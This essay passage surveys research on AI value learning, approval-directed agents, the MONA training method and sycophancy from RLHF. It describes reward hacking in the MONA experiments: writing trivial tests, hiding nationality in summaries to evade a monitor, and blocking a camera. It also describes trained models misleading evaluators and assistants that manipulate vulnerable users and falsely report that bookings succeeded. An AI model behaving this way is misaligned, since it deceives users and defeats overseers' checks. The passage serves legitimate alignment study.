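- Value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. If the missing part is the requirement that somebody be conscious, everything is lost. But a future without adventure might still be a good one, so the damage depends on what is missing.

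The thesis is an argument against fixed goals such as Hibbard's original reward, but it allows designs in which the AI keeps consulting people or evidence about them. Learning from examples does not guarantee safety, however. In the version of the smiley story in Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015), programmers give a value-learning algorithm happy, smiling people as examples of high value. The resulting AI makes people smile while it is weak, then covers the universe with smileys once it is strong.

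### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard never accepted the smiley argument, but he withdrew his proposal. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he wrote that the AI would maximise its reward "by modifying humans" so that they would be easier to satisfy. He called this an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. He considered the smiley argument moot now that he had acknowledged the true error.

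However, the two errors are independent. An AI could recognise happiness perfectly and still drug people to produce it, or never alter anyone and still mistake a smiley for a happy person. Yudkowsky raised both errors in 2003, when he said that a euphoric drug would satisfy the reward just as the mannequins would. In his answer about his wife, Hibbard rejected both the drugs and the doll.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), replaced the reward for happiness with a design in two stages. In the first stage, an AI that cannot act watches people and builds a model of the world, including a model of what each person values. Many separate AIs of human-level ability, which Hibbard assumes to be safe, talk to people on its behalf. From all the programs that could have produced its observations, the learner picks the one with the highest value of

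P(observations | program) × 4^(−length of the program in bits),

which rewards a good fit and penalises length. Hibbard proves that this learner has no reason to do anything except report its best model. Its score depends only on observations made before the report, and it makes no predictions about what people will do with the report.

A second AI then acts in the world, choosing actions by their effect on people's ratings. Hibbard saw that he would repeat his old mistake if the AI used the model of each person to find how they would rate their life, on a scale from 0 to 1, after it had acted. Suppose a woman today would rate an active, varied life at 0.8 and a life of drugged contentment at 0.2. The AI could alter her so that she rated drugged contentment at 1, and its score would rise from 0.8 to 1.

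He therefore has the model of each person as they are at the start explore a simulation of the future and rate it. Drugged contentment then scores 0.2 however the woman would feel about it afterwards, and the AI gains nothing by changing her mind. The total score of a future is

U = (1/n) × Σ f(u),

where n is the number of people alive at the start, u is the rating that each of them gives the future, and f is a curve that rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones. With f(u) = 1.5u − 0.5u², for example, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.26 to the sum, while raising one from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.14. The AI therefore gains more by helping the people who are worst off, as a mother would. The list of people is also fixed at the start, so the AI cannot improve its score by creating people who are easy to please, or by killing those who are not.

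This design also changes the smiley objection, because nobody has to define a smile. The model of a person who explored a galaxy of smileys would presumably rate it near zero. Hibbard argues that since every sane person gives human extinction almost the lowest possible value, the AI's own measure will do so too. But the models are learned from examples, with a bias towards short programs, and the AI would use them to judge futures unlike anything in the data. The modelled person also sees only a short stretch of the simulated future, so a strong optimiser might find a future that looks wonderful in that stretch but is bad overall.

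Hibbard offered no proof that the second AI would avoid all unintended behaviour. He noted that looking at a life is different from living it, and that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. He also thought that the AI should probably update its model of people's values as they change and new people are born, though he saw risks in letting its goal evolve. Finding the best program is possible in principle but requires far more computation than any real computer can do.

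The paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's own organisation. Hibbard's *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) compares the design to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. Hibbard called his weighting in favour of dissatisfied people "a hack". He also left open how people today would rate a future in which their own values had changed. By 2012, Hibbard, the best-known advocate of building love into machines, had moved to a form of value learning.

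### Do machines that learn concepts well answer the objection?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought that the smiley AI was incoherent. His paper *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2014) proposed adding code that would check the AI's plans against what its programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and replied that an AI designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why such an AI would not check with the programmers first. In his view, the story works only if its author has secretly ranked efficiency above everything else.

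Loosemore is right that a designer could require permission before every important action. But if the AI maximises its programmers' satisfaction, rewiring them scores higher than obeying them, even if the AI has no special preference for efficiency. A rule that forbids action without permission avoids this if the AI's concept of permission is sound and it treats the rule as binding.

Loosemore also argued that the doomsday stories assume a machine that reasons from explicit statements and never doubts its conclusions. A mind more like a brain would satisfy many weak constraints at once, so context could correct a bizarre inference. Today's neural networks are closer to a brain-like mind. But the tank story is about a neural network, and the argument from labelled examples does not require a machine that reasons by logic.

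Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) draws a more useful point from Loosemore, that an AI that took "make people happy" to mean "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would also misunderstand requests to turn off the lights or write a sonnet, and would fail its tests long before it became dangerous. Sotala also found the complexity of value less alarming than before, because programs trained on simple language tasks had turned out to build rich internal models of the world as a side effect. He still defended the weaker claim that values are harder to learn and internalise correctly than most other concepts.

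One of his reasons is that the same behaviour in tests can have several inner explanations. He describes a person with no emotional empathy who believed for years that other people cried deliberately, to win sympathy. The person was charming and socially successful throughout, and discovered the mistake only when a partner was crying in their arms. An AI could similarly behave well around people while having a quite different idea of what matters, and extend that idea in a direction nobody wanted.

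Deep learning makes the literal smiley even less plausible. Hibbard proposed to use voices, body language and forecasts of health as well as faces, and a modern network trained on all of these would probably learn something far richer than the shape of a mouth. It could still go wrong in a subtler way, because people label examples by what they can see and hear, and they are sometimes mistaken. A network that predicts their labels as accurately as possible must also predict their mistakes, so the concept that fits best is "looks happy to a human judge". A strong optimiser with that concept would have a reason to produce people who look happy whenever someone checks, rather than molecular smileys, which would fool nobody.

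After capable language models arrived, the dispute turned to what earlier arguments had claimed. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separates three tasks: getting an AI to understand human values, obtaining a usable function that rates how good any outcome is, and getting an AI to care about that function. Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, expected the second task to be hard, though he does not accuse them of denying that an AI could understand values. He argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, showed the second task to be easier than they had thought, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally followed the intention behind an instruction. A successor that could also interpret images might therefore judge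 outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

Barnett has good evidence about what MIRI once said. In a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" portrayal of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail that way. MIRI's defenders reply that the main difficulty was always the third task, making an AI pursue any chosen goal at all. Yudkowsky's 2006 emails partly support them, since he granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile. But he also described the problem as conveying the right boundary, and language models have made real progress on that problem.

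The progress also affects the timing in the smiley story, where the AI understands what people mean only once it is too powerful to correct. Barnett quotes a remark that Yudkowsky praised in 2010, that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. Language models learned what people mean by "happy" while they were still weak enough to retrain, so designers can use that knowledge to train later models.

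A model that rates ordinary outcomes well may still be a poor target for a strong optimiser. Tests only check whether the model agrees with people about the outcomes they thought to ask about. An AI that searches for whatever the model rates most highly will also find the model's mistakes, including any that the tests missed. This is Goodhart's law applied to a learned concept. A sufficiently capable AI could also interfere with the machine the model runs on or the information it receives.

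Understanding a concept well also doesn't ensure that an AI acts on it. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, whether the late snapshot of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader.

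## Seeking approval and acting as people would approve

Hibbard's final design used ratings from people as they were at the start, so the AI had nothing to gain from changing their minds. The same idea separates two ways of building an AI around approval. An approval maximiser picks the action it expects to earn the highest human rating afterwards, whereas an approval-directed agent picks the action its overseer, the person whose judgement guides it, would rate highest if they considered it now.

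### One set of ratings, two choices

Let r(h, a) be the rating that an overseer in state of mind h gives to an action a. Let h₀ be the overseer's state of mind now, and hₐ their state of mind after the agent has done a. The approval maximiser picks the action with the highest value of

E[r(hₐ, a)],

and the approval-directed agent picks the action with the highest value of

E[r(h₀, a)],

where E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. An approval maximiser can raise its score by doing something better or by changing the person who judges it. An approval-directed agent gains nothing by changing that person.

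Suppose an assistant has to report on the business plan of a user who is also its overseer. It could write an honest report, or a flattering one that leaves out the weak sales figures. It could also manipulate the user into admiring whatever it writes. The user's ratings out of 10 are as follows.

| Action | Rating now, on considering it | Rating later |
|---|---|---|
| Write an honest report | 7 | 7 |
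| Write a flattering report | 3 | 9 |
| Change the overseer's mind | 0 | 10 |

The approval maximiser changes the user's mind, while the approval-directed agent writes the honest report. The user rates the flattering report only 3 now because they are considering the whole action, including the missing sales figures. Later they will have only the report to go by. If they did not know about the missing figures now, they might rate the flattering report 9 straight away, and the approval-directed agent would flatter them too. Using present approval removes the agent's motive to change the user's mind, but the user still has to know what the action involves.

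The later ratings also assume that each trick works. Suppose instead that the user sees through flattery half the time and then rates it 3, and that attempts to change the user's mind fail half the time and then earn 0. The expected rating is then 6 for flattery and 5 for mind-changing, so an approval maximiser writes the honest report. If its flattery comes to work 90% of the time, the expected rating for flattery rises to 8.4, which is higher than the rating for honesty. If its attempts to change the user's mind come to work 95% of the time, their expected rating is 9.5, the highest of the three. An approval maximiser can therefore pass every test of honesty while it is bad at deception. The approval-directed agent's choice does not depend on how good it is at deception, as long as the user knows what it proposes to do.

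### Christiano's proposal

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in a 2014 essay, republished on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an AI, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. With an AI that can answer questions in ordinary language, estimating a rating could be as simple as asking what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

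Hugh does not normally rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings instead. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can spend longer on each decision than a real person could. He can also judge very small decisions. In chess, he might rate each of the program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of only its final move. If the program made billions of these choices and Hugh thought hard about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than he is.

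Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. To avoid this, Hugh could approve of crossing only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, or he could make the ratings reflect the stakes. If he rates crossing safely 1, falling into the river 0 and a detour 0.995, Arthur takes the detour.

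Christiano expected errors in such an agent to be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions superficially, Arthur would do careless work, and people would soon notice. An AI with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the error to avoid being corrected. Arbital's *Act based agents*, also by Christiano, describes a very wide range of good-enough behaviour around the right behaviour. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of its killing them. An AI that is anywhere near the right behaviour will also ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, so it will get better over time. It can also repair flaws in its own design if its overseer would approve.

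This argument works best when nothing in the system selects for errors. Goodhart's law applies here too, because an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted rating will tend to pick one that the prediction overrates. Christiano's examples of obviously bad actions are still reassuring, since even a poor model of Hugh would rate murder low, but they are less reassuring about actions that look good and are subtly harmful.

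An approval-directed agent has only as much foresight as its overseer, so overseers have to keep up as agents become more capable. Christiano thought they could, because they could use every available technology, including other approval-directed agents. They would not need to match an AI's speed, since a person could take days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. They could also delegate the work to people they trusted. An agent, Arthur, might first advise its overseer, Hugh, on how to oversee it, and later oversee a more powerful successor.

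*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a hierarchy, in which a chain of agents helps the human at the top approve more accurately. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) discusses a version in which the model being trained helps a person oversee it, so oversight improves as the model becomes more helpful. An early mistake could spread up such a chain, because each overseer relies on agents that earlier overseers approved. Christiano hoped that small steps would make mistakes easier to catch. He meant the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then.

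Christiano was also wary of idealising the overseer, Hugh, too far. A person who thought about a question for an extremely long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. He therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

### Judging a change by the standards one has now

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compared approval-directed agents with an older answer to wireheading. Suppose an AI's utility function, its rule for scoring outcomes, counts the bridges it has built. The AI discovers that it could edit the rule so that the score is always a million. If it tries to maximise whatever number the rule will produce, it will make the edit. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading.

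An observation-utility agent avoids the problem by judging every plan, including a plan to edit its utility function, with its current utility function. That function counts bridges, and an AI with an edited function would have no reason to build any, so the edit scores badly. The formulas for approval have the same structure, with the overseer in place of the utility function. The idea is older than Demski's essay. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), traces it back through Daniel Dewey's work of 2011 to Nick Hay's of 2005. After Dewey's work, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analysed the idea in detail.

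An AI whose utility function measures how much people like a plan has no reason to edit that function, but it can still raise its score by deceiving or manipulating people. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. An approval-directed agent deals with it by judging each action by what people think of it now. A plan to brainwash the overseer then gets a low score, because the overseer who judges the plan has not been brainwashed.

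Demski pointed out that the comparison leaves two problems open. Designers need a reason to trust the AI's learned model of human judgement and an agent that can compete with systems that plan ahead.

### A stand-in for the overseer

Byrnes explains that designers cannot use a real person to evaluate the AI's plans. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, so an AI doing a useful amount of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Many of its plans would also be in terms no human could read. The overseer inside the AI therefore has to be a learned imitation, which can differ from the real overseer in ways that the AI ends up exploiting.

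The design can also fail because of its training data. Suppose engineers train the imitation on ratings that Hugh entered after each action had taken effect. If some of those actions had changed his mind, an accurate imitation would predict his approval after the change, and an agent that followed it would behave like an approval maximiser. Christiano sketched a version that learns from examples in roughly this way, with Hugh free to rate past actions. He expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, but he would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

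Christiano's main reply to the worry about exploitation was that Arthur should choose its mental steps, as well as its actions, by whether Hugh would approve of them. Hugh would disapprove of Arthur searching for actions that he overrates, so Arthur would not search for them. However, Arthur would then need to predict reliably what Hugh would think of each mental step, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Christiano also wanted Arthur to consult the real Hugh sometimes when the stakes were high, even if it thought it knew the answer, in case it was wrong.

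Demski suggested that people could judge invented cases, too. If an AI learns to build bridges from labelled examples, the concept "people labelled this as a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as "this is a bridge". People could separate the two by judging an imaginary world that has bridges but no one to label them. The same method could help separate good actions from actions that merely get good ratings. It works only if the AI can explain what it has learned in terms people understand, which Demski considered a large problem of its own.

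### Plans the overseer cannot follow

The overseer also has to understand the agent's plans. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing new nanotechnology that wonders whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is made up, but the overseer might understand a real research idea just as little and be unable to tell whether it was worth trying. An agent that needs the overseer's approval may then have to give up its best ideas.

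Defenders reply that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it, and that an AI can explain its plan first. Christiano also argued that the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, for example, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it given the AI's evidence. This makes the task more manageable, but a very capable AI may still know far more than a person can take in. Explanations are also risky, because an AI that earns approval for persuasive explanations has a reason to make them persuasive instead of accurate.

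Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for training such agents would ever produce very powerful AI. He still thinks the basic idea is worth saving, partly because he sees a human version of it in pride. He leaves both of Demski's problems open.

### Whether goal-seeking comes back

An approval-directed agent still picks the action with the highest score, as a goal-seeking agent does, so critics ask whether it would also trick the overseer. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects versions of this objection along with Christiano's replies. Christiano mainly replies that the agent compares single actions, not long plans, so a series of actions that ends in brainwashing goes ahead only if the overseer would approve of every action in it. IssaRice notes that this depends on what counts as one action. Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as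 a single action, and an action that broad can contain a whole plan.

If an overseer rates every chess move by the exact chance of winning after it, assuming perfect play from then on, an approval-directed agent that always picks the highest-rated move will play exactly like an agent that plans the whole game to win. The two differ when the ratings contain mistakes. A planner that gets its reward at the end of the game can discover a strategy that the overseer would never have rated highly, whether brilliant chess or tampering with the scoreboard. An approval-directed agent will do neither unless the individual steps look good to the overseer.

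Training on one step at a time also need not produce short-sighted thinking, because Arthur may have to work out where a move leads to predict what Hugh will say about it. Rice records the worry that the best way to predict a person might involve creating processes inside the AI that have goals of their own and eventually take over. In 2014 Christiano thought the most important remaining question was probably whether one could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-seeking inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

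### MONA

For years the debate was mostly theoretical. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

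Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent at each step to increase the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A first step that earns nothing can therefore be worth taking if it makes a large reward possible later. Under MONA, the training process considers only

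rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is an approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the step helps with the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, and the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. It can still gain by fooling the overseer about the step it is taking.

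Their first test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. The model received a programming problem, wrote ten test cases for it, then wrote code to pass them. The test cases earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. It might, for example, test a counting program only on an empty list, then write code that always returns 0. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, although the overseer's feedback was the same in both cases.

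In the second test, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected each one from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses in favourable terms. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

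In the third test, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode as soon as it detected a box going in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could score nearly twice as much by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do so. A fully short-sighted agent did not, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer did not approve of it. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was often still a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating.

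These results show that the length of the horizon can cause reward hacking, since the feedback was otherwise the same. They do not show that short-sighted training is enough. Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, is an interview with Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. Filan points out that trivial test cases are correct, so a reward for correctness alone would have given the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner agrees that the language model that graded the tests probably also scored thorough ones slightly higher. He thinks this is realistic, because people would find trivial tests odd even if they did not see what was wrong. MONA thus depends on an overseer who slightly prefers good steps to the first steps of a trick, but the overseer need not recognise the trick.

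### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection weakens if approval depends on what happens after a step. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model in training learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the reward hacking returned. The overseer has to judge whether a step seems like a good idea without checking how it turns out.

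The overseer can base approval on anything from pure judgement to real results. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option, used in the main experiments, is to ask how useful the step would be to the agent. The overseer could also use a forecast from a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. But traders in the loan case might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, leading the overseer to approve of something the overseer did not understand. If the overseer bases approval on the real outcome of the whole task, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

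Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test learned overseers. In the data released with the original paper, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and cheated 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two trained predictors, one of intended behaviour and one of cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The agent from the best run also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

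Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails to push one box into a hole is unlikely to discover a trick that requires more steps. Longer runs would show whether cheating returns as the agent becomes competent. Heath tested only this small grid, and the question remains open for language models with learned overseers.

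### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

An agent trained with MONA will not learn strategies whose value its overseer cannot see, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder, then later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably have discouraged it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. The loss may be worth accepting where the reward is unreliable and a baffling strategy could be either brilliant or harmful.

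In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. In a companion post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent might still carry out a long harmful plan if every step happened to look best to its overseer. The agent might also acquire a long-term goal that its training never rewarded. A reader asked in the comments whether an agent trained this way would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. One reply was that the agent would often correct its mistakes. For example, if it is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves of a click on the menu, the overseer will probably approve of going back at the next step.

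Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had raised a harder problem in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. An overseer rates a step by imagining where it leads, and an AI can exploit this. Suppose an AI is writing a book and the overseer rates its first paragraph. The overseer imagines a book that will sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI, and rates the paragraph highly. Although the training covered only one step, it rewarded the start of a long and harmful plan. Dividing the work into smaller steps gives the AI less room to mislead the overseer with any one of them, but it does not correct the overseer's mistakes about where the steps lead.

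MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming test, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer, and the researchers had to discourage this with a penalty for long code. Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them, is another such trick, because a model can win approval with a single flattering answer, without planning ahead or first changing the overseer's mind.

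## What happened to language models trained on human approval

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is the closest thing to a real test of approval as a goal for AI, and it is one likely cause of sycophancy.

### How ratings become reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing, which produces a base model. Developers then usually train it to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, so people don't have to rate every answer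 the language model tries. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn choices into scores. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If raters choose A 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula takes no account of why they chose it. A may be more accurate than B, or it may only repeat what the user already believes.

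RLHF is an imperfect test of approval as a goal, because a model rewarded for approval need not want it. Like the agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin, the model may have learned only habits that happened to earn reward, such as agreeing and apologising. Developers also use other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the answers. A model also usually has no information about its raters and no chance to influence them over time. The experiments therefore show which behaviour approval rewards, but a capable agent that wanted approval might behave worse.

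### Assistants that agree with the user

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers asked the assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and sometimes added that the user liked or disliked the text. Their comments were more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when the user disliked it. In another test, the researchers asked factual questions and then told the assistant they didn't think its answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

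An assistant should sometimes give way, because the user may know better, but the assistants also gave way when they had the right answer and the user was plainly wrong. When asked who wrote each of a set of famous poems, every assistant could name the poet. If the user credited a poem to someone else, the assistants often went along with the mistake, and one discussed John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

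The researchers looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's training data. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, then used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted people's choices. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. Their bias towards agreement was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%.

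Sharma and colleagues also compared how the reward model used for Claude 2 scored convincing answers that endorsed a misconception and answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

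Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two forms of sycophancy decreased. Human ratings were therefore probably one of several causes of sycophancy.

### How a small bias grows

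Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(β*r*),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards reward.

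Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the agreeing answer a reward about 0.41 higher, and training multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. If raters instead choose the correction 60% of the time, training divides those odds by the same factor.

| Pressure (β) | Agreement if raters lean towards it | Agreement if raters lean towards correction |
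|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

A mild preference among raters, good or bad, can thus become a nearly fixed habit in the model. The example assumes that all agreeing answers earn the same reward. If a few of them earn extremely high rewards, strong optimization pressure can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average. But if the original model almost never agrees with false claims, training has little to amplify.

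Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models trained on human preferences favour agreement over truth. They wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correction scored higher on the rest. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

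Work on open models supports the view that some sycophancy comes from the later stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models in five families, ranging from base models to finished releases. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. If the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included supervised fine-tuning as well as learning from preferences, so ratings may not be the only cause. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

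### Wrong answers that look right

A model can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks and had people check the results. In the first, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and 10 experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

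The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of arguments like these. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose simple tests because people checking code mostly wrote simple ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
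|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

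A training process that rewards whatever evaluators accept will favour persuasive mistakes over obvious ones, even without any intention to deceive. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code on purpose, but it did little better than chance on their own model. However, the experiments used small models and strict time limits, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors.

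### Learning which users can be manipulated

Wen's evaluators were strangers to the model, but when an assistant learns from its own users, each conversation contains clues about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user.

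In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to rate the assistant badly when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated the assistant highly if it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

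Not everyone would reward such encouragement, so the researchers next made only some users manipulable. Even when these were just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice, as an approval maximiser would.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in these models. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

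The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble. They concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. But the result for 2% of users means the simulation only has to be accurate about a small minority.

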